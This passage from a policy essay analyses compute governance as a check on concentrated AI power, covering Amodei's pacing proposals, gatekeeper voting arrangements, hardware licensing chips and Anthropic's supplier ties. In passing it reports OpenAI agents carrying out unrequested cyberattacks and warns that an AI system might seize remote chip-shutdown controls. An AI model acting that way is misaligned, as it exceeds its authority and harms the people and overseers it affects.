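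A cap on each developer's share of the world's compute would mainly stop the winner of one round of AI development from buying up the compute everyone needs for the next. It wouldn't slow AI down much. The world's total compute has recently been tripling each year, so a developer at the cap could still triple its own. The cap also wouldn't equalise the labs, because one with better algorithms gets more from the same chips.

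The main difficulty with capping a developer's share of compute would be deciding which compute to count as that developer's. Google uses some of its chips for its own models and rents others to other developers. A cap based on ownership might force Google to stop buying chips that its competitors would have rented. A cap based on use would require a regulator to know what each customer was doing, including whether two start-ups were secretly working for the same lab. If the cap applied to shares of the world's compute, the regulator would also need a reliable count of China's. Perhaps for these reasons, such caps seem to have attracted little interest, and none of the main pacing proposals of 2026 centers on one.

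Requiring approval for the largest training runs has had more support. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) describes a version that Amodei proposed in June. Independent assessors would test every model trained with more than a set amount of compute, and the state could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Amodei still thought the measures he had previously supported, including transparency laws and export controls, were worth having, but he had decided by then that they "are not enough".

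The June proposal uses compute only to decide which models to test. It also controls when a company may release a model, but this would do little to restrain a leading company that kept its best model for its own research. Restraining that company would require approval before it trains the model or before it starts using the model internally.

A fixed compute threshold would, over time, restrain smaller developers as well as the leader. Suppose a government sets it at the size of this year's largest training run, and the largest runs grow fourfold a year. Next year the threshold would cover runs a quarter the size of the leader's, and the year after, runs a sixteenth the size. Smaller developers would then need the same approvals as the leader, with fewer lawyers to help get them. To keep restraining mainly the leader, the threshold would have to rise with the frontier, for instance by applying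 only to runs more than half the size of the largest so far. But a rising threshold would also exempt models that would have needed approval before, however dangerous they are.

Limits on the pace of progress, as opposed to size, could require a developer to wait between generations of models, or to show that its safety measures have improved before it increases capabilities. Followers can close the gap if the limits apply only to companies at the frontier, but the leader stays the same number of months ahead if the limits slow everyone equally.

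Slowing all developers equally could still limit the concentration of power, because a lead of a few months gives less of an advantage when progress is slower. Preventing a sudden acceleration might therefore limit the leader's power about as well as taking away some of its chips.

### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

Amodei has combined limits at home with export controls abroad. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued in September that AI was advancing too fast for safety work to keep up. He was worried by how much AI now contributes to AI research, and by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He proposed three steps:

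1. Frontier companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
2. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone could verify compliance.

The United States would keep its export controls on China throughout. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". This may well be true, and it probably helped win over his competitors. But it also shows that he didn't intend the plan to reduce the leader's advantage, which is the problem according to the argument for compute gatekeeping.

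The agreement between companies could also conflict with competition law, since a regulator may see a cartel when competitors agree to develop their products more slowly. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern within the labs that working together would bring antitrust scrutiny, and mentions that Anthropic had asked regulators which kinds of safety coordination they would permit. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging". Regulators would have reason for scrutiny, because labs that meet to agree on a slowdown could also agree on prices or on keeping out a newcomer.

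*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the plan into an outline for legislation on 30 November. Parekh explains that the legislation would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and report serious incidents. The government or its licensed testers could block internal training as well as releases, which closes the gap in the June proposal. Capability thresholds would hold back any model whose safety and security hadn't improved to match. Companies would also have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.

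Anthropic has voluntarily started on some of this, with its 14-day wait and the later start for its next model. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could lengthen over time. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial". That is true in a race between American labs a few months apart, but six weeks is small compared with the three to six months that may soon be added to the American lead over China. Amodei also calls the voluntary steps experiments, so Anthropic could drop them.

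Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. This is sensible if the models are dangerous, but it could increase the company's advantage over everyone outside it, because Anthropic's own staff can keep using them. Delaying training is much better than delaying release if the goal is to spread power.

Amodei's requests for export controls are further along than his requests for limits at home. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei backs three export-control bills, including the MATCH Act. Amodei responds to the worry that China would overtake a slower America by saying that there are other ways to restrain China and that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. But if Congress passes the three bills and ignores his outline for domestic limits, it will widen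 the lead without requiring any precautions. Anyone who supports export controls because they make room for a slowdown should want Congress to pass them together with the domestic limits.

### Who would decide the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) thinks Amodei is sincere but objects to letting him shape the rules. Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei proposed slowing it. Karpf thinks each part of the September plan benefits Anthropic, and he expects the company to revise any part that hinders it. For example, Amodei wants the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, which would cost its competitors more than it would cost Anthropic.

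Karpf is most persuasive on the embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks accept supervisors because the government makes them. An evaluator who is there only by the company's invitation can't stop it from doing anything. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so evaluators earning a fifth of that would be tempted to apply for one. If the industry's own funders matched that salary, the evaluators would hardly be independent. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at Enron.

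Events since September partly support Karpf. METR took no payment from Anthropic and publicly disagreed with it, so the evaluators have been less compliant than he feared. But Anthropic controlled what METR could publish, and METR had no power to make the company act on its findings. Amodei's November outline would give testers legal authority, which addresses the complaint about voluntary monitoring but not the complaint that the leading company is drafting the law. Lawmakers could address that second complaint by adopting the parts of the outline they like and taking the thresholds and waiting periods from another source.

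The government's own response so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September. It commits the companies to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Amodei welcomed it as support for steps like his embedded evaluators. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, was less impressed, summarizing its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

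An audit under the Accord might reveal that a company was pulling ahead of its rivals, but the company's own board would decide how to respond. The board works for the shareholders, most of whom would welcome the lead. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the commitments binding. Even binding commitments wouldn't limit how much compute a company could have or how fast it could advance.

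### Which controls use compute and which are in force

Of the measures discussed here, the only one that is both legally binding and enforced through compute is the one aimed at China.

| Measure | Whom it restrains | Role of compute | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US export controls, including the November rule | Chinese companies | Government withholds chips and remote access | In force |
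| Cap on a developer's share | The leader | Government withholds chips above the cap | Not adopted |
| Amodei's June testing proposal | Developers of the largest models | Decides which models need tests | Proposed |
| Amodei's November outline | Companies at or near the frontier | None needed for the waits or capability thresholds | Proposed |
| Anthropic's wait and training delay | Anthropic | None | Voluntary |
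| White House Accord | Six companies | None | Signed, voluntary |

Pacing rules could make more use of compute than Amodei's outline does. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their chips, so a government could order cloud providers to cut off a developer that trained a model without approval. That would be faster than a lawsuit and harder to ignore than a fine. It would be less effective against Google, which owns its data centres, unless chipmakers also refused to supply it with more chips.

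Compute controls are better suited to limiting the size of training runs than to limiting how a model is used. An inspector can estimate the size of a run from the number of chips and how long they ran. A rule against using a new model for research is much harder to check this way, because chips running safety experiments look the same from outside as chips running experiments to make the next model more capable. Enforcing such a rule requires people inside the company, and Karpf's worries about those people would apply. Limits on size are cruder, since a lab could make a good deal of progress through many small experiments, but they depend less on the leader's cooperation.

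Premise 4 is therefore true of some controls that governments could adopt, but not of the main ones they have adopted. Under the November rule, American officials can deny a data centre in Singapore the chips it would need to provide a Chinese company with the equivalent of more than about 760 H100s. No comparable American rule limits how many chips an American company may use.

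## How the arrangement of gatekeepers changes their power

Premise 5 is that the gatekeepers' own power would be less concentrated than the power they prevent. Counting gatekeepers is not enough to test this, because three are not necessarily safer than one. Depending on how their decisions combine, three gatekeepers can block innocent projects more often than one would, or hardly ever stop a dangerous project.

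### Three ways to combine three gatekeepers

Gatekeepers are in series if a developer needs all of them, so any one can block a project. The makers of lithography machines, chips and fast memory are roughly in series. Gatekeepers are in parallel if they are interchangeable, so a project stops only when all of them refuse. Cloud providers with spare capacity are roughly in parallel. In a threshold arrangement, a project stops when at least k of the n gatekeepers refuse, for instance two out of three.

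Suppose three gatekeepers decide independently. Each has a 0.5 chance of refusing a dangerous project and a 0.1 chance of abusively refusing an innocent one, perhaps to protect a favoured company.

In series, a project goes ahead only if all three gatekeepers allow it. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875 for a dangerous project and 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271 for an innocent one. In parallel, a project is blocked only if all three refuse. The chance of that is 0.5³ = 0.125 for the dangerous project and 0.1³ = 0.001 for the innocent one. If two refusals are enough to block a project, the chance of a block is the chance that exactly two refuse plus the chance that all three do, which is 0.375 + 0.125 = 0.5 for the dangerous project and 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028 for the innocent one.

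| Arrangement | Chance of refusing a dangerous project | Chance of refusing an innocent project |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One gatekeeper | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Three in series | 0.875 | 0.271 |
| Three in parallel | 0.125 | 0.001 |
| Two of three must refuse | 0.5 | 0.028 |
| Three that all obey one state | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Gatekeepers in series stop most dangerous projects, but they also block more than a quarter of innocent ones. Gatekeepers in parallel almost never abuse their power or restrain anyone. The two-of-three rule stops dangerous projects as often as a single gatekeeper does, with less than a third as much abuse.

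If all three gatekeepers obey one state, the figures return to 0.5 and 0.1 under every arrangement, because that state makes the only decision. The two-of-three rule loses its advantage when just two of them obey the same state, because that state's two votes settle every case. In series, the third gatekeeper could still block projects.

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, worked out how many committee members should have to approve a project. If each of n members votes yes with probability p, the chance that at least k do so is the sum, from j = k to n, of C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j members out of n. The same formula gives the chances of refusal in the table if p is instead the chance that a gatekeeper refuses.

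The best rule depends on how common dangerous projects are and how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose one project in 100 is dangerous. By Sah and Stiglitz's method, the two-of-three rule is best if allowing a dangerous project does between about 7 and 64 times as much harm as blocking an innocent one. Putting the gatekeepers in series is better above that range, and putting them in parallel is better below it.

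A catastrophe would be far more than 64 times as bad as one lost project, which would seem to favour series if gatekeepers shared the same goals and differed only in their judgement, as Sah and Stiglitz assume of committee members. But a gatekeeper might deliberately block its friends' competitors. The harm then goes beyond the lost projects, because every developer has to keep that gatekeeper happy. Anyone who worries about concentrated power should count this as a much greater harm, which strengthens the case for a threshold.

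### What independence adds

The two-of-three rule reduces abuse because abuse succeeds only when two gatekeepers target the same project, which will rarely happen if they have separate interests. The general result is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. It applies to a majority vote on a question with a right answer, where all voters are equally likely to be right and vote independently. If each voter is right more than half the time, a larger group is more likely to reach the right answer, and the chance approaches certainty as the group grows. A larger group does worse if each voter is right less than half the time.

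Gatekeepers are right when they refuse dangerous projects and allow innocent ones. The table shows how the chance that a majority refuses depends on the chance that each gatekeeper refuses.

| Number of gatekeepers | Innocent project, each refuses with chance 0.1 | Dangerous project, chance 0.6 | Dangerous project, chance 0.5 | Dangerous project, chance 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
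| 3 | 0.028 | 0.648 | 0.5 | 0.352 |
| 5 | 0.009 | 0.683 | 0.5 | 0.317 |
| 11 | 0.0003 | 0.753 | 0.5 | 0.247 |

Independence therefore lowers abuse without weakening restraint only if each gatekeeper has at least a 0.5 chance of refusing a dangerous project. The original example uses exactly this minimum. If gatekeepers usually let dangerous projects through, perhaps because they profit from them, a majority vote would be even more likely to let one through than any of them would be alone.

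Adding gatekeepers also helps less when they are only partly independent. Suppose there is a 20% chance that some shared pressure makes all the gatekeepers act as one, and that otherwise they decide independently. The chance that three of them abusively refuse an innocent project rises from 0.028 to about 0.042. With eleven it is about 0.02, and adding more would not reduce it further. Past the first few gatekeepers, weakening the shared pressure helps much more than adding another.

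The shared pressure can also come from a source other than a government. If every gatekeeper relies on the same safety test, a developer that cheats on it fools them all.

### Charging for consent

When gatekeepers are arranged in series, a buyer needs the consent of every one, and each can charge for it. In 1838 the French economist Augustin Cournot imagined one monopolist selling copper and another selling zinc to makers of brass, who need both. Each monopolist ignores the sales the other loses when the price of brass rises, so the two metals together cost more than they would if one firm owned both.

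The same thing could happen with permission to train a model. Suppose 100 developers want it, and the most that each would pay ranges evenly from nothing to $100 million. A single gatekeeper that wanted as much money as possible would charge $50 million, and 50 developers would go ahead. Three gatekeepers in series would each charge $25 million, for a total of $75 million, and only 25 developers would go ahead. Together the three would earn about $1.9 billion, less than the single gatekeeper's $2.5 billion. With n gatekeepers the total fee is 100n/(n + 1) million dollars, so ten would together charge about $91 million, and only nine developers would go ahead.

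The legal scholar Michael Heller called this kind of problem the tragedy of the anticommons, in which a resource is underused because too many owners can each block its use. Gatekeepers could also demand things other than money in return for access. A government, for example, might want a chip factory on its territory or support in a trade dispute.

High fees are a poor way to restrain a front-runner, which can probably afford them. They drive out the developers with the least money, whether or not those developers' projects are dangerous. An anticommons could therefore increase the front-runner's advantage even if no gatekeeper meant to favour it.

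Gatekeepers in parallel can't charge as much, because a developer can go to a cheaper one. The same is true when a developer needs approval from any two of three gatekeepers, since no single one is indispensable.

But gatekeepers can collude. If three in parallel agreed on a price, they could charge the same $50 million as a monopolist. Collusion over fees would help developers who face gatekeepers in series, because the total would fall from $75 million to $50 million. However, gatekeepers that can agree on fees can probably also agree on whom to refuse, and they would then no longer be making those decisions independently.

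A developer might also bribe the gatekeepers, and their arrangement determines how many it would have to bribe. In series, it would need all three to get a dangerous project approved but only one to get a competitor's project refused. In parallel, it would need one for approval and all three for refusal. Under the two-of-three rule, it would need two in either case.

*A Capture Theory of Committees*, which studies bribes for approval, finds that whoever appoints a committee of experts should add members with decisive votes even if they bring no new information, because each one makes the committee more expensive to bribe. The best committee is larger when the person seeking approval has more at stake or the experts are easier to bribe. Keeping the members' identities secret can also help. Secrecy might work for a panel of technical assessors, but it is hard to see how governments could be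 anonymous. And if every extra member can block a project, a rich developer has more people it could bribe to stop a competitor.

### Measuring a gatekeeper's voting power

An index of voting power measures how often a member's vote changes the outcome, which can differ greatly from its share of the votes. The best known is the Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf. It is based on every combination of members whose votes would be enough to approve a project. A member is critical to a combination if the project would fail without its vote. A member's Banzhaf index is the number of combinations to which it is critical, divided by the sum of these numbers for all members.

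In the hypothetical agreement between five countries, any three can approve a training run, so by symmetry each country has an index of 20%. If two of them always vote together, the pair is critical to six combinations, three with one other country and three with two. Each of the other countries is critical to two combinations, one with the pair and one in which the three outsiders approve without it. These counts add up to twelve, so the pair has an index of 50% with 40% of the votes, and each outsider has an index of about 17%. If a third country joined the pair, the bloc would have all the voting power.

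Veto rights can matter more than the number of votes a group holds. The United Nations Security Council has fifteen members, and a resolution needs nine votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members. Each permanent member has a Banzhaf index of about 16.7%, and each of the ten others has about 1.7%, so the permanent members have more than four fifths of the voting power with a third of the seats.

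The index is seriously limited as a way to compare gatekeepers because it gives three equal members a third each whether they are arranged in series, in parallel or under a two-of-three rule. Measures developed by the sociologist James Coleman separate the power to prevent approval from the power to bring it about. In series, any member can turn every approval into a refusal, but can turn only one in seven of the vote combinations that produce a refusal into an approval. In parallel, these figures are reversed. Under the two-of-three rule, both are one half. All these measures treat every combination of votes as equally likely, so they show how much power the rules alone give each member, without accounting for alliances.

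### Licences and chips that need several signatures

A government could create a threshold without new technology by passing a law that forbids cloud providers to start a training run above a certain size until two of three named regulators have approved it. This would work only if the providers obeyed, and the government could change the law whenever it liked. Several states could write the rule into a treaty, but each would still physically control the chips in its territory.

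Some researchers would therefore like to build the rule into the hardware. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes an early version, in which two institutes each give the other some control over when their AI systems can run. Its simplest example is a computer program that won't start until several people have entered their passwords. The model itself could also be divided among several parties, so that each holds a part and none can run or train it alone. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists this as unsolved, partly because it is unclear how much computing power one party would need to reconstruct the missing parts.

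The most detailed proposal is for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, would put each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks what the chip is doing. A large training run would work roughly like this:

1. The developer describes the run to the authorities and asks for a licence.
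2. Each authority that approves signs the licence with a secret cryptographic key.
3. The second processor checks the signatures and lets the run start only if there are enough of them.
4. The licence expires after a set time, and the authorities decide whether to renew it.

The licence has to expire by itself because the chip's owner could block a shutdown command. If somebody opened the enclosure, the device would erase its keys and could destroy the chip's circuits.

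Petrie and colleagues mention licences that need a signature from any one of a set of governments (gatekeepers in parallel), from a majority of them (a threshold), or from all of them (gatekeepers in series). The number of signatures required could be set in the chip's software, so the same hardware could support very different distributions of power.

The authorities need to know enough about a run to judge it, but developers won't want foreign governments to see their methods. Sastry and colleagues suggest cryptographic proofs that would confirm particular facts about a run without revealing the rest. They also warn that hackers, or even an AI system, might take over a mechanism for switching chips off remotely. A threshold also helps here, because stealing one authority's key wouldn't be enough to start a run.

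Each government would also have to trust hardware that its rivals helped to make. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a processor for every device, and the device would lock if the processors disagreed. Each bloc could also build its own enclosure, with one inside the other. In their illustration, this duplication might raise the cost of security from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost.

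### What happens when the approvers disagree

If every state must approve a training run, any state can stop it, but if every state must approve a new rule, any state can leave developers free to do whatever the old rules allow. A front-runner's government could use a veto over rules to block any new limit on its own labs. As Aarne and Petrie point out, the state most willing to take risks would then decide how cautious the rules were.

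Aarne and Petrie also consider letting a large majority of states change the rules, instead of giving every state a veto. The majority could then act against a single state, for instance by slowing down a type of chip that it uses more than anyone else. They expect major powers to insist on a veto for this reason. But they note that some people would welcome a majority's power over a single state as a protection against concentrated power, and states might accept it if none knew which of them would be outvoted. This arrangement seems clearly better than a veto for everyone at restraining a front-runner, although the front-runner's government has the most reason to refuse it.

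An agreement that requires unanimity would also eventually become too strict if it kept adding states. Sah and Stiglitz found that as a committee grows, the best number of approvals to require grows too, but by less than the number of new members. Aarne and Petrie's suggestion that smaller states share one collective vote would limit this problem.

Chips that need regular updates could give states another kind of veto. In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, each set of rules expires after perhaps three months, so that nobody can keep using an old version. If the states couldn't agree on the next version, every chip would lock, so any state could demand concessions in return for its signature. A state that had secretly disabled the controls on its own chips could shut down everyone else's by refusing to sign.

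To prevent this, a majority could have the power to extend the old rules. With only three blocs, though, two could still threaten the third. If one signature were enough for an extension, a state could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. Aarne and Petrie also propose a permanent minimum that no government could take away, such as the right to run small clusters. This would protect ordinary users from abuse much better than it would protect a country that wanted to build frontier AI.

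Even a well-designed scheme could increase concentration if one state escaped it while the rest remained bound. Aarne and Petrie use a model to estimate when two rival blocs would keep to an agreement. In the model, preserving the balance of power is worth 1 to each bloc, winning an AI race is worth W, and losing or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If d is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and w is the chance that the first bloc to cheat wins if there is no catastrophe, each bloc does better by keeping to the agreement as long as W × (1 − d) × w is less than 1.

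With W at 1.5 and d at 10%, a bloc would need a better than 74% chance of winning for cheating to be worthwhile. If winning were worth twice as much as the existing balance, 56% would be enough. A government that believes the winner of the race will gain lasting power over everyone else is likely to value winning highly, so the agreement becomes less stable as premises 1 and 2 look more plausible.

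### How close the hardware is

Chips that need several states' approval for a training run are not ready. In April 2026 Ansari rated this kind of control "speculative", his lowest rating, and found no prototype. Nobody had settled how to manage the keys, who should hold them, or what to do if a signatory stopped responding.

Some components are further along. Nvidia's H100 chips can already check that their basic software carries a valid signature and prove to an outsider which software they are running. But Ansari reports that these features did not yet work across many chips at once, and a large training run would need them to.

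Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, wanted flexHEGs to be ready for large-scale use by 2027. They estimated that adding the hardware to all leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful at the frontier. If manufacturers started in December 2026, the process would finish between mid-2030 and late 2034.

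Adding parts to existing chips would be faster. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought developers could probably design and test one version of this approach in under two years, though most of the verification methods they reviewed needed years of research. Changing only the chips' built-in software would be faster still, but less secure. Petrie and Aarne describe how an attacker who briefly disturbs a chip's voltage while it checks a signature can make it accept a forged one.

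By the time the hardware is widespread, developers may also have found ways to avoid it. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), limits on large training runs work only if advanced models still need large, monitored clusters and models small enough to escape the limits are not dangerous. Distributed training, which splits a run between many sites, threatens the first condition, because each site could be small enough not to need a licence. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters this way, across continents and at ordinary internet speeds. Frontier models are still far larger. Governments could respond by requiring licences for smaller clusters, but many more universities and companies would then need several states' permission to use their own chips.

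## How independent the firms and allied states are

Having several gatekeepers instead of one reduces abuse of power only if they make decisions independently. But many companies that supply compute own shares in the labs that buy it, and the allied governments that could interrupt chip production rely on the United States for machine parts and military protection.

### Suppliers that invest in their customers

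Anthropic's suppliers are the easiest to trace because the company has had to describe its finances for its stock-market listing. Like OpenAI, it rents most of its compute from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported in June that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have also invested in Anthropic.

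The investments and the purchases tend to come together. In November 2025, Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed $30 billion to Microsoft's cloud, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The investment site inter.capital puts Anthropic's commitment to Amazon at over $100 billion across ten years. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, a newsletter that studies company filings, describes a credit facility from Amazon that becomes available as Amazon delivers the compute. Another company owes about $35 billion that it borrowed to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. The chipmaker Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion of that debt, so it could lose a great deal if Anthropic stopped paying.

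| Company | What it supplies to Anthropic | Has invested in Anthropic | Builds models of its own |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | Chips and data centres | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Chips and data centres | Yes | Yes, near the frontier |
| Microsoft | Data centres | Yes | Yes, and owns part of OpenAI |
| Nvidia | Chips, mostly through cloud providers | Yes | Yes, mainly open-weight |
| SpaceX | Data centres | No known stake | Yes |

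The investors have little formal control over Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), "strategic business partners" hold most of its non-voting shares, while a company owned by the founders will have 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters. Amazon therefore can't vote to stop a dangerous project. It could withhold compute, but it would then damage its own investment and lose one of its largest customers.

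Google gains when Anthropic does well, because it is an investor and supplier, but it also gains when Anthropic falls behind, because it develops Gemini. Neither interest has much to do with whether Anthropic's next model is safe. The four investors also share a reason to favour Anthropic over a newcomer that none of them has backed, so if one turned the newcomer away, the others would be more likely to do the same.

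Companies further up the supply chain have fewer ties of this kind. TSMC makes chips for Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and would gain little by helping one lab against another. But ASML paid €1.3 billion in 2025 for about 11% of the French AI developer Mistral.

### SpaceX as supplier and rival

SpaceX competes directly with the labs it supplies. It bought xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February 2026. In May it agreed to rent Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, to Anthropic, which Elon Musk had called "evil" three months earlier (Axios, *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic was badly short of compute, and SpaceX had some to spare. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had struggled to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres.

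Anthropic's first contract with SpaceX gave it about 325,000 Nvidia chips across two sites for $1.25 billion a month. After three months, either company could end it with 90 days' notice. By October, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), they had enlarged the deal so that Anthropic would pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers everything, and up to $120.5 billion in total. Neither company can now give notice before January 2027 on one agreement and March 2027 on the other, so SpaceX could take back the first batch of chips in April 2027 at the earliest.

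Google also rents computing power from SpaceX. In June it agreed to pay $920 million a month until mid-2029 because it needed more capacity for its own cloud customers (The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026)). Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up* puts the number of chips at roughly 110,000 and says either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice after 2026. That is about $8,400 per chip per month, compared with about $3,800 in Anthropic's original contract. Newer chips may explain much of the difference, but SpaceX seems able to find customers willing to pay high prices.

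In May, Musk claimed that SpaceX had the right to "reclaim the compute" if a customer's AI harmed humanity. Simon Willison, a software developer, presumed that Musk would decide what counted as harm (Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*). Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the contract contained such a clause. But SpaceX hardly needs one, since it can end the contract for any reason or none. Musk also said that SpaceX might take capacity back if compute became "super tight" (Jain (2026), in *Elon Musk Warns SpaceX Could Pull Back Anthropic's $45B AI Compute Deal*), which is when SpaceX, as a rival AI developer, would most want that capacity for itself.

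SpaceX could also use the notice period to raise its price. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued in November that during a shortage SpaceX could end the contract and offer the same compute back at two or three times the price, leaving Anthropic almost no choice but to accept. *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), quotes Musk's reply that the clause works both ways, because SpaceX's revenue would fall if compute became cheap. Doubling the price would take Anthropic's bill to about $74 billion a year, roughly its entire annualised revenue. Tripling the price therefore seems unrealistic, but SpaceX could still demand a large increase.

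SpaceX also depends on Anthropic. An unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter. But SpaceX told the US securities regulator in June that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because compute was so scarce. As long as that is true, Anthropic isn't very hard to replace, even though it supplies a large share of revenue.

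Anthropic's main protection is its other suppliers and its plans to set up its own data centres. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives one total for its planned spending, while Mowshowitz puts its commitments at roughly $800 billion. If those totals include the SpaceX contracts, SpaceX accounts for 15% to 21% of them. Losing SpaceX would set Anthropic back but not stop it. After reports that Anthropic might stop renting from SpaceX after mid-2027, Musk replied that SpaceX would happily take the compute back (凤凰网, *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力*, 2026).

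A refusal by SpaceX would mostly move power from one lab to another. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Anthropic used about 1.19 million H100-equivalents and SpaceX about 615,000, a ratio of roughly two to one. Colossus 1 has around 300,000, according to Epoch AI's May newsletter. Moving that many from SpaceX to Anthropic would raise the ratio to nearly five to one, and taking them back would reverse the change. Both companies have grown since, so the current ratio will differ. But one contract between two competitors can substantially change the balance between them, and no public authority has to approve it.

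### Whether a supplier would refuse a leading lab

Cloud companies sometimes cut customers off. In January 2021 Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler after about a day's notice, but Parler was a small customer. In 2020 TSMC stopped making chips for a much larger customer, Huawei, which had provided about 14% of its revenue the year before. It did so because the US government had forbidden it to continue. No supplier seems to have refused a leading lab compute because of what the lab was building.

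During a chip shortage, a supplier loses less money by refusing to serve a lab, because someone else will rent the chips. The refusal also does more harm to the lab, which can't easily find replacements. In late 2026, any single cloud provider could probably afford to refuse Anthropic or OpenAI. But the other providers could earn several billion dollars a month by making room for the lab, so they are unlikely to join the refusal unless a government orders it.

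The US government has already come close to giving such an order. In February 2026, after Anthropic declined to drop its limits on military uses of its models, the defence secretary announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all military contractors, so the announcement, taken literally, would have cut Anthropic off from most of its compute at once. The formal measure that followed was much narrower, and Anthropic challenged it in court. Still, a dispute unrelated to how much compute Anthropic had could have forced cloud providers that look like separate gatekeepers to act together.

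### What the allies hold

American allies control several stages of chip production that are essential for adding advanced capacity. The firms involved include ASML, TSMC, the South Korean memory makers, and the Japanese companies that supply about 90% of advanced photoresist, the light-sensitive chemical that lithography machines print on. The United States has some leverage over each of these firms' home countries.

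| Ally | What its firms supply | American leverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Netherlands | All EUV machines | ASML's light sources come from San Diego |
| Japan | Most advanced photoresist, and the machines that apply it | American technology in its machines, military protection |
| South Korea | Most high-bandwidth memory | American machines in its factories, military protection |
| Taiwan | Most advanced chips and packaging | American machines and design software, arms sales |

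The allies have a far smaller share of the finished AI data centres. *The Compute Coalition*, a June 2026 paper for the Carnegie Endowment (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy 2026), reports that almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States as of May 2025. All of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than the one Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no large publicly known AI cluster in operation. Although South Korean firms make most of the memory for the world's AI chips, almost all of it therefore goes into other countries' data centres.

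A newer estimate is similar. About 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and roughly 10% in China, according to Epoch AI figures cited in *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI* (Croucher, 2026). Even if American allies had all of the remaining 18% or so, which they don't, the United States would have about four times as much as all of them combined.

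Phillips-Robins and colleagues think allies could narrow this gap mainly by building faster. In their financial model, a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime, and a company should be willing to pay at least double the American price of electricity to open a year sooner. The United States and the United Arab Emirates top their ranking, largely because projects there finish quickly, and Germany comes last. A one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India.

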